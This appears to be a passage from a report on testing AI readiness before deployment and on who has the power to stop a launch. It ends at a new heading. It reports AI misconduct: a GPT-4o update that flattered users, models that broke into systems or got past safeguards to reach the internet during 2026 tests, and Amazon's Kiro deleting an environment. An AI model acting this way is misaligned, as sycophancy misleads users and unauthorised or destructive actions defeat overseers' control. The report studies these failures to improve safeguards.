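A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows that radiologists working with software can do better than radiologists alone. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that method or to one in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

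Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening, and doctors diagnosed another 82 before the women's next screening was due, so screening detected 80.5% of the cancers (338 ÷ 420). Without AI, radiologists found 262 and doctors diagnosed 93 later, for a detection rate of 73.8%. False alarms were no more common with AI. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

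The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower with AI. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that AI lowers this rate, but it is good evidence that the radiologists could do far fewer readings without missing more cancers.

The trial's design avoided the problem with the sepsis model. A radiologist still looked at the mammograms that the software rated as low risk, and so could find cancers it had missed. Following the women until their next screening also revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologists had missed. Because the trial measured the reduction in work, the health service did not need to promise one in advance.

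The results apply to that software, used in that way by trained radiologists. They don't show that adding a radiologist would make a poor system safe, or that one radiologist would be enough if the clinic also halved the time for each reading.

### When human review works

Reviewers need enough time to reach their own conclusion. Managers can estimate that time by measuring how long people take to decide the same kind of case without the system. If that takes 20 minutes and the plan allows two, reviewers will mostly just approve the output. Software can safely shorten the work by finding the right page in a patient's records, but the reviewer still has to read it.

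Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system. A radiologist has the mammogram, and a doctor deciding whether a patient can go home can read the nurses' notes and call the nursing home. Where possible, reviewers should record a first opinion before they see the system's answer, because an answer such as "17 days" makes it hard to judge the case afresh. Someone should also check a sample of the cases that the system did not flag.

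Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, and their pay or job security must not depend on how often they accept its output. A quota for overruling it would be just as bad, because reviewers would reject correct answers to meet the quota.

Managers can still hold reviewers to account for the quality of their decisions. They could slip 50 cases with known errors into the normal workload and count how many the reviewers catch. naviHealth's managers could have asked a second group of doctors to decide a sample of cases without the forecast, and checked how many patients went back to hospital soon after payment ended. An organisation that runs such checks before launch can make the results one of its conditions for going ahead.

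## Technology companies: do launch dates and usage quotas override testing?

The companies that build the most advanced AI employ specialists to test it, and they write their own rules for when a model is ready to release. They also compete with rivals that are rarely more than a few months behind, so every week of testing has a commercial cost. They usually commit in advance to a release date, and some also set targets for how much their own staff use AI.

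### GPT-4o's week of testing

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons. GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, was its first big chance to apply a new protocol for such tests. Three people anonymously told The Washington Post, for a July 2024 article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and the testers finished in a week despite complaints from employees.

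"We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The team had expected this problem, so in April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would have changed the product but not the date, so nobody would have had to argue for a delay. But the plan could work only if a problem showed up within the week and someone had time to recognise it. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds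 of thousands of dollars, and warned the advisers who review the results that their time would be limited.

The launch date clearly shortened the testing, but nothing suggests that it led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. OpenAI was testing for catastrophes, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and no such catastrophe followed. But that is weak evidence that a week of testing was enough, just as the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence that its seals were safe.

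Two former OpenAI employees thought the problem went beyond one launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o came out and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a product's shipping date. He had left in February, so he can't have been describing GPT-4o's final tests. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future.

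### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company explained the decision to launch in unusual detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before releasing an update, it ran several kinds of check:

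| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations, which could block a launch | None measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the update to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

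OpenAI's update had scored well, but expert testers had raised what the company called "subjective flags". OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had begun training the model partly on the same ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If people tend to rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well on a test that uses them.

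Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the expert testers sensed that something was wrong but had no numbers to prove it, while those in favor of release had plenty. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor in its explanation, though a company writing about its own mistake might leave such things out. On the available evidence, encouraging measurements were enough to outweigh the testers' doubts, even without a promised release date.

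Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

A few days is still long enough to cause harm at this scale. If the flattery led one user in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful, that would be 5,000 people out of 500 million users, but a small A/B test could easily miss it. The test might also count anyone harmed as satisfied, since they got an answer they liked.

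OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and its release notes had said too little about what had changed. OpenAI made these promises within a week of withdrawing the update, so they show what it intended but not whether a tester's doubts have since stopped a launch.

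Withdrawing a model is also much harder once people are used to it. In August 2025 OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it introduced GPT-5. Platformer called the result the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI restored the old model within about a week. Some users had formed strong emotional attachments to it, a sign of a risk that OpenAI had not tested for in April.

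### Safety rules that depend on rivals

AI companies publish policies that state which safeguards a model needs before release. As Barkett and colleagues point out, the same companies define, apply and enforce these policies, so they can also loosen them. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026. TBPN Digest (2026) describes the new version as essentially permitting the company to release models it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its policy in April 2025, for cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

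Anthropic's main reason is that a pause by one developer does little good if others keep training and releasing models. A spokeswoman also told Time that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal talks about safety had made little progress. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new policy sets no conditions that a model must meet before deployment, and that Anthropic no longer commits to maintaining its ability to pause.

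Such a clause ties every company's safeguards to those of the least careful one. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has a 10% chance of releasing a comparably risky model in a given year. The chance that at least one will do so is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and the clause then applies. The company also decides for itself whether the rival's model is comparable, when it has a strong commercial reason to think so.

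How much extra harm this does depends on the danger. If criminals can already use a rival's model to plan a cyberattack, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk. But if the danger is that a model will break into other computers on its own, as several did during tests in 2026, each new model adds risk regardless of what rivals have released.

Many people inside these companies say the pressure is real. In July 2026, their employees began signing the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They write that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Executives have some interest in describing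 their own haste as unavoidable, but more than a thousand of their staff signed the same statement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. They might all prefer that everyone slows down rather than nobody, but each gains by carrying on whether or not the others stop. Without an agreement, they all carry on.

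### Companies that waited

The companies have nevertheless slowed down several times. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

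Starting in April, Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. If the company applied those criteria strictly, results rather than a set date determined when the engineers returned.

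Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit working on AI standards, told Nolan that these were good first steps, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both pauses came after models had broken into real systems or otherwise acted without permission.

A company can hold a model back from customers and still use it internally. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. That month Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, known as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using Model 2 "heavily" for its own coding and other work. A company that does this postpones the risk to customers, but its own systems depend on the model in the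 meantime.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced delays that no incident had forced on the company. News reports sometimes ran them together, but Anthropic took three separate steps:

- It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse.
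- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment.

Anthropic's pause in releases is the best evidence that launch dates do not always override testing. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company postponed some launches because it found that its filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Its February policy would have allowed it to follow rivals in some circumstances, but did not require it to.

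Amodei said the six-week training delay was meant "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 further employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers.

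Waiting may have been easier for Anthropic than for most companies. It had raised $81 billion by selling shares earlier that month, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it didn't need a launch to pay its bills. Its shares rose by about 7% after it announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't punish caution, though one morning's trading doesn't prove that they reward it. The company also had a reputation to repair. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition of critics had just declared that it was not a safe AI company.

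OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic about delaying. In September, it put off training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies have acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors when they slow down.

### How much time the delays buy

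The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put Anthropic's announcement into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during the delay.

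The 14-day wait has a larger effect, if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time that AI is taking over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. In both cases, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

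Critics who want development to stop find this far too little. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

These estimates are about how fast AI advances in general, not whether Anthropic's next model will be safer. The people securing and aligning that model get six more weeks even if superintelligence arrives only three days later. The value of those weeks depends on what happens in January. Amodei says the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. Unless Anthropic has written down what would satisfy it, so that the start of training depends on a test, it has mostly replaced one date with another.

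### Amazon's target for weekly AI use

Technology companies also use unfinished AI in their own work. According to the website AI Productivity, Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and managers closely tracked how many did. SoftwareSeni's *Amazon's Internal Probe*, a post on a software supplier's blog, also mentions an 80% target. Neither source is strong. Amazon says it doesn't require teams to use AI tools, which could be true even if it has a company-wide target.

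Amazon had good reason to encourage the use of AI tools. Clare Liguori, a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had found that early tools raised her productivity by only about 10–20%. The median reported gain in Amazon's newer pilots was 4.5 times, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer.

In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The paper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also cites a senior employee who said there had been at least two such outages in recent months. The Stack quotes the employee as calling them "small but entirely foreseeable".

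Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It says the engineer was using an account with broader permissions than expected, so the fault lay in access control and could have happened with any tool. It also says the interruption affected a single service and no customer asked about it. This may be a fair account of the technical cause, but controlling access is part of readiness. An organisation that lets an AI tool act unchecked with an engineer's full permissions isn't ready to use it. Afterwards, AWS began requiring a colleague to review access to its live systems.

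A bigger failure followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". That month it called engineers to a meeting about a "trend of incidents". The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor and described uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon called the review "part of normal business" in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

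The company later played down the role of AI again, telling Fortune that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI and that none involved code written by AI. HackerNoobTips, a weak source, reports that the line about generative AI had disappeared from the note before the meeting. The note's original wording and the company's account don't necessarily conflict, because an engineer can cause an outage by following an AI tool's advice without using any code it wrote.

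This evidence does not show that the target caused the outages. Nobody has reported that the engineers used Kiro in December to raise their usage figures, and a developer can meet a once-a-week target by asking AI to write a comment. Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that layoffs had left their units dealing with more urgent incidents every day, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. The stronger criticism is that Amazon measured how many developers used AI before it had settled how they could use it safely, and added the reviews only after the outages.

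Those reviews will be hard to sustain if AI delivers the gains Amazon hopes for. Suppose ten junior engineers each make two changes a week, and a senior engineer spends 30 minutes checking each one, for a total of 10 hours a week. If AI lets the juniors make 4.5 times as many changes, checking them takes 45 hours, and the senior engineer can keep up only by spending less time on each change.

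## Testing readiness before cutting staff or setting a date

Amazon added its senior reviews only after the outages. Several other organisations also committed themselves before finding out what their systems could do. A few well-known methods reverse that order. None needs new technology, but each takes time or money, and each interrupts a different step between a promise and an unsafe launch.

### Writing the criteria first

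The simplest safeguard is to write down what a system must achieve before anyone announces a saving or a date. A council that wants to automate rent support might decide that no more than 1% of its refusals may be wrong, and that anyone refused must be able to reach a member of staff within two days. Those who want to launch must then show that the system meets these conditions. Otherwise, those who want a delay may have to prove that it isn't ready, as happened the night before the Challenger launch. Setting the conditions in advance also makes it harder to change a test after a bad result, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

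Thinking of the right criteria is the hard part, because some of the worst failures happen outside the model. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts a method that engineers use for aircraft and nuclear plants. An analyst lists the losses people care about, draws a diagram of who controls what, and asks which actions could lead to a loss, including acting too late or not at all. The analyst then works out how each unsafe action could come about and writes a requirement to prevent it. For the council, the loss might be an eviction, and the unsafe action might be refusing a claim because a payslip is missing. If that could happen because a letter went to an old address, which an accuracy test would not reveal, the council could require staff to try a second way of reaching the applicant.

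Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three systems, including a warning tool for sepsis in premature babies. Their case studies show that analysts can apply it to AI, but not that it prevents harm. The method also takes time. For one system, the lead researcher met developers monthly for eight months.

### How many cases a test needs

A criterion such as "under 1%" also determines the size of the test. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a team that tests n cases and finds no errors can be 95% confident that

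true error rate < 3/n (approximately)

A claim of under 1% therefore needs about 300 clean cases, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the first claim needs about 460 clean cases. Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

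If errors do appear, the team needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Errors found | Cases needed to claim an error rate under 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 475 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 775 |

The team should decide in advance how many cases to test. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the team makes changes that don't help and retests the system ten times, the chance of at least one run without an error is about 40%.

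A small test can also fail a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Testing 3,000 cases and allowing up to 20 errors is just as strict with a system at the 1% limit, and passes the 0.5% system about 92% of the time. At ten minutes a case, though, checking 3,000 cases takes 500 hours rather than 50.

The cases have to be independent. If 300 claims come from workers at one employer, the system may get them all right for the same reason, so the team learns little about how it handles claims from other employers. Somebody also has to look for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A team that counts only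 complaints may record no errors even when the system has made some, because nobody complained.

### Easy tests and hard cases

The 3/n rule covers only cases like those in the test. Suppose 80% of a service's cases are easy and 20% are hard, and the system passes a test on 300 easy ones. If it gets every easy case right but 15% of the hard ones wrong, its error rate after launch will be 3%, three times the 1% limit.

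A random sample is better but may still contain too few hard cases. Of 300 random cases, only about 60 will be hard. Even if the system gets all 60 right, the team can conclude only that its error rate on hard cases is below about 5% (3/60). To show that the rate is under 1%, the team needs 300 hard cases, which it can pick out itself or get by testing about 1,500 random cases.

Companies often give an AI system the simplest work first and add harder work once that goes well. A chatbot might reset passwords for six months without trouble before managers let it handle disputed bills. Its success with passwords is almost no evidence that it can handle disputed bills, so each new kind of work needs its own test.

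### Shadow running and parallel running

Shadow running lets a team test on real cases without putting anyone at risk. It produces a count of errors, which is stronger evidence than a launch that nobody has complained about yet. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, it also captures the mix of cases and working conditions that older test data may miss. States that take the Medicaid grace period can use that time in much the same way on a large scale.

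*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault that only a test of this kind revealed. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, the researchers had built a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that needs surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients while the doctors, who couldn't see its predictions, treated the children as usual. The score fell to 0.50, and the model marked all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including 387 that weren't.

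The new patients were younger, and their obstructions were more often on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files and was now receiving PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The researchers were right to collect new cases for that trial, since they had used the first set to repair the model.

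The doctors had wanted the model to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. The broken version met that criterion because it flagged every kidney, so the team also needed a limit on false alarms. In the second trial, even the repaired model caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys but also flagged about 293 of the other 636. About four out of five of its warnings were therefore false. A hospital might accept that if a warning leads to a closer look, but not if it leads straight to an invasive test.

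Parallel running goes further. The organisation runs the whole new process, including letters and payments, beside the whole old one, and resolves any differences before anything takes effect. A company changing its payroll software, for example, might calculate everyone's pay on both systems for three months. Running the whole process could reveal a late payment file or a letter with the wrong date, which a test of the model alone would miss. If the new system fails, the organisation can keep using the old one instead of launching a faulty system or stopping the service.

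If automation is expected to save £10 million a year, running the old and new processes in parallel for three months postpones £2.5 million of those savings, and somebody has to investigate differences between their results. The parallel run has to be in the budget from the start. It won't catch a mistake that both processes make.

### A small share of live cases

Eventually the system has to make real decisions, because shadow running can't show how people will respond to its decisions. Starting with a small share of cases limits the damage. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases a day and the system gets 5% of them wrong. Launching it on 1% of cases instead of all of them cuts the number of people who get a wrong answer from 500 a day to five, and the team still has 300 cases to examine after three days.

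Managers should choose those cases at random. Volunteers tend to be more confident with technology than other customers, and a branch that offers to go first is probably well run. The trial also has to last long enough for errors to appear. If people who are wrongly refused a benefit need two months to gather documents and appeal, their appeals won't show up in a two-week trial. The team can find errors sooner by having staff decide a sample of the same cases from scratch.

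This stage keeps a small fault from becoming a large backlog. Its main drawback is having to run two services at once. Staff need two sets of instructions, and some customers may ask why a neighbour got a different answer.

### Release gates

A release gate makes the launch depend on the results of these tests. An organisation might set one gate after shadow running, another after the trial on 1% of cases and a third at 10%, and stop at each unless the system has met the criteria. If a team finishes building two months late, the launch then moves by two months, whereas without gates the team would take that time out of testing. Managers who use gates can't promise a firm launch date, though they can still promise the date of the next test.

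Checking only the model would miss most of the conditions for readiness. Legara and colleagues propose a framework for judging institutions when making this decision. Its five dimensions match the conditions listed earlier: approval and fit with daily work, data, reviewers, money, and a legal basis. A team uses them to place a system at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. The framework has no total score, so a generous budget can't make up for having no legal basis. Some gaps stop a deployment, others limit it to a pilot, and others only need watching.

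The school system behind the framework held back one of its two projects, a tool that estimates children's measurements from photographs, because the training data covered too narrow a range of schools. The tool is now somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot, and any wider launch has to coincide with the start of a school year. The other, a reading tool, began as a different project, which the team abandoned because the data it needed did not exist. The reading tool is now in a limited pilot. Before it goes further, reviewers want the team to compare its results with those of the schools' existing screening and plan for changes of leadership.

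Legara and colleagues derived the framework from these cases, so the cases can't show that it works. They call each of the five dimensions necessary, but two projects in one school system can't establish that. They ask independent teams to try the framework in other sectors and countries. They also mention no promised savings or job cuts in either project, and it is much easier to hold back a promising tool when nobody has already spent the money it should save.

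### Cutting jobs after the results

A company can announce a rule for cutting jobs instead of the number it will cut. For example, it might say it will reduce support staff only after the AI system has consistently resolved a set share of ordinary cases for eight weeks, and only by as much as the measured workload has fallen.

The workload matters because some cases take longer than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 800 are easy and take staff five minutes each, while 200 are hard and take 20 minutes each. Each group takes 4,000 minutes. A system that settles all the easy cases has a resolution rate of 80% but removes only half the work. A company that cut 80% of its staff would have less than half the people it needed.

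Waiting for test results before cutting staff means paying wages for longer. The service described earlier kept 60 workers because it planned for a 70% resolution rate, but the real rate was 50% and it needed 100. Keeping the other 40 for the first three months, at £3,000 a month each, would have cost £360,000. It would have prevented a backlog of 180,000 contacts, which works out at £2 per contact.

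After the cuts, the company still needs staff in reserve in case the system gets worse or customers start asking about something new. In the same service, each percentage point fall in the resolution rate would give staff another 100 contacts a day, which is enough work for two people. A reserve of 20 workers would cover a fall of ten points and cost £720,000 a year. It would not cover a complete failure, so the company would also need another plan, such as a contract with an outside call centre. Reserve staff lose their skills if they stop doing the work. Giving them a random share of live cases keeps them in practice and lets the company keep comparing the system with people.

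### Setting dates and savings from past projects

Some promises can't wait for tests. A finance department may need a figure for next year's budget before anyone has bought a system. Reference class forecasting gives it a better one by using the results of similar past projects instead of the planners' own estimates. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea, and Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned it into a method for planners. A planner

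1. collects past projects similar to the new one
2. works out how their results compared with their forecasts
3. adjusts the new forecast to reach the chance of success the organisation wants.

Suppose a company expects to save £10 million by automating its claims department. It finds ten similar projects, which delivered 110%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20% and 0% of the savings their managers had promised. Half of them delivered at least 70%, so the company has about an even chance of saving at least £7 million. Eight delivered at least 40%, so if it wants to be about 80% sure of keeping its promise, it should promise £4 million.

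Past IT projects show why an ordinary safety margin isn't enough. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared the final and estimated costs of 4,677 projects. The median project came in on budget, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a small number of projects went far over. The paper's fitted curve implies that, of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about one in eight cost more than ten times their estimate. Some of the extreme ratios come from tiny projects, such as one with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000. But the data also leave out abandoned projects, and including them would probably make the results worse. Engineering News-Record reports that Oxford researchers found that planners also overestimate the ratio of benefits to costs, by between 50% and 200%.

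The best evidence for the method comes from British transport, where the government made the method compulsory for large projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average overrun was 5% for 39 projects approved after that, compared with 38% in an earlier government study of 50 projects. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. In the United States, which did not use the method, planners aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

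The comparison is imperfect because the earlier study covered many kinds of public projects, not only transport, and Park counted only cost increases that came after a project's full design. The method also works partly by raising budgets, which doesn't make projects cheaper. But an organisation about to cut jobs based on a forecast mainly needs that forecast to be realistic.

There is little evidence from outside engineering. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies and found generally positive results with some exceptions, such as a large Danish public project whose estimates did not improve. Sponsors can also cheat by submitting a low estimate, knowing that someone will raise it later. In a study of 57 hydropower projects, reference class forecasting would have prevented some that lost money but also some worth building.

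Similar past projects are hard to find for AI, because a chatbot from 2023 is a poor guide to what a 2026 model can do. But a large part of any rollout is buying the system, getting access to data and winning approval, and better models may not speed those steps up much. In the project that measured children from photographs, for example, negotiating access took much longer than early development. An organisation can use past projects to estimate how long those steps will take, and test the new model to see what it can do.

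### Do gates become paperwork, or slow down useful systems?

Managers who have sat through approval meetings often object that the gates become paperwork. Evidence on medical devices partly supports them. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The study linked only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials and found that researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. All the devices had passed a formal gate, but hardly any had evidence that they helped patients. National approval also doesn't show a hospital how a device will perform on its own patients and equipment. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) calls the shortage of such local evidence a major gap.

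A readiness check is less likely to become a formality if the system must reach a set score on new cases. The Toronto model would have passed a review of its documents, which correctly listed a score of 0.90, but it failed when researchers ran it on the next 150 patients.

That trial took about five months. If the hospital had started using the model in August, doctors would have received a warning about every kidney and soon learned to ignore the warnings. The delay was worthwhile, but researchers who want more silent trials had good reason to publish this one, and nobody knows how often such trials find a serious fault. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, describes silent evaluation as useful but not yet standardised, and found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

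Shadow running can also get a system into a hospital sooner. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which AI software analysed chest X-rays without radiologists seeing its results. Because nothing changed for patients, the hospitals' governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation. The evaluation team then used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

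Larger trials don't usually produce unfavourable results for AI either. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* describes a review of 39 randomised trials, 77% of which favoured the AI tool. Most of the trials were small, and unsuccessful trials are less likely to be published. But a trial as large as the Swedish one on breast screening can give a health service good reason to adopt a tool.

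Not every system needs every step. A shop can reasonably release a recipe chatbot straight to a small share of its customers, but an agency whose system can stop benefit payments should complete all the steps.

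## Who has the power to stop a launch

A release gate offers little protection if the executive who promised the launch date can waive it. Organisations and governments have tried to prevent this by giving someone else authority over the decision, or by requiring anyone who overrules a warning to do so openly. Very few of these arrangements let an outsider block a launch.

### Safety staff outside the launch schedule

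Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to avoid this by having safety staff report to someone who isn't responsible for launch dates. These staff should be able to delay or halt a deployment, and the managers trying to ship it should not be able to overrule them.

They also recommend that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure. A written answer takes a manager a few minutes and leaves a dated record of why the company set a warning aside. It does little good if the people making the decision never see it. Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone will be enough, because the organisations they studied drifted into danger while largely following their rules.

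NASA tried a stronger version after it lost the space shuttle Columbia. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery. They feared that foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that a delay would create more schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched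 on 4 July and returned safely.

Even at NASA, the head of the agency could still overrule the specialists, and the safe return doesn't show that Griffin was right to do so. But he knew about the objection, gave a reason for rejecting it and had a fallback for the crew, whereas the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had never heard about the waived constraint.

It is harder to tell how much power safety staff have inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive announced the company's delays in November 2026, so those delays don't show whether its safety staff could have forced one against the chief executive's wishes.

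### Written orders from British ministers

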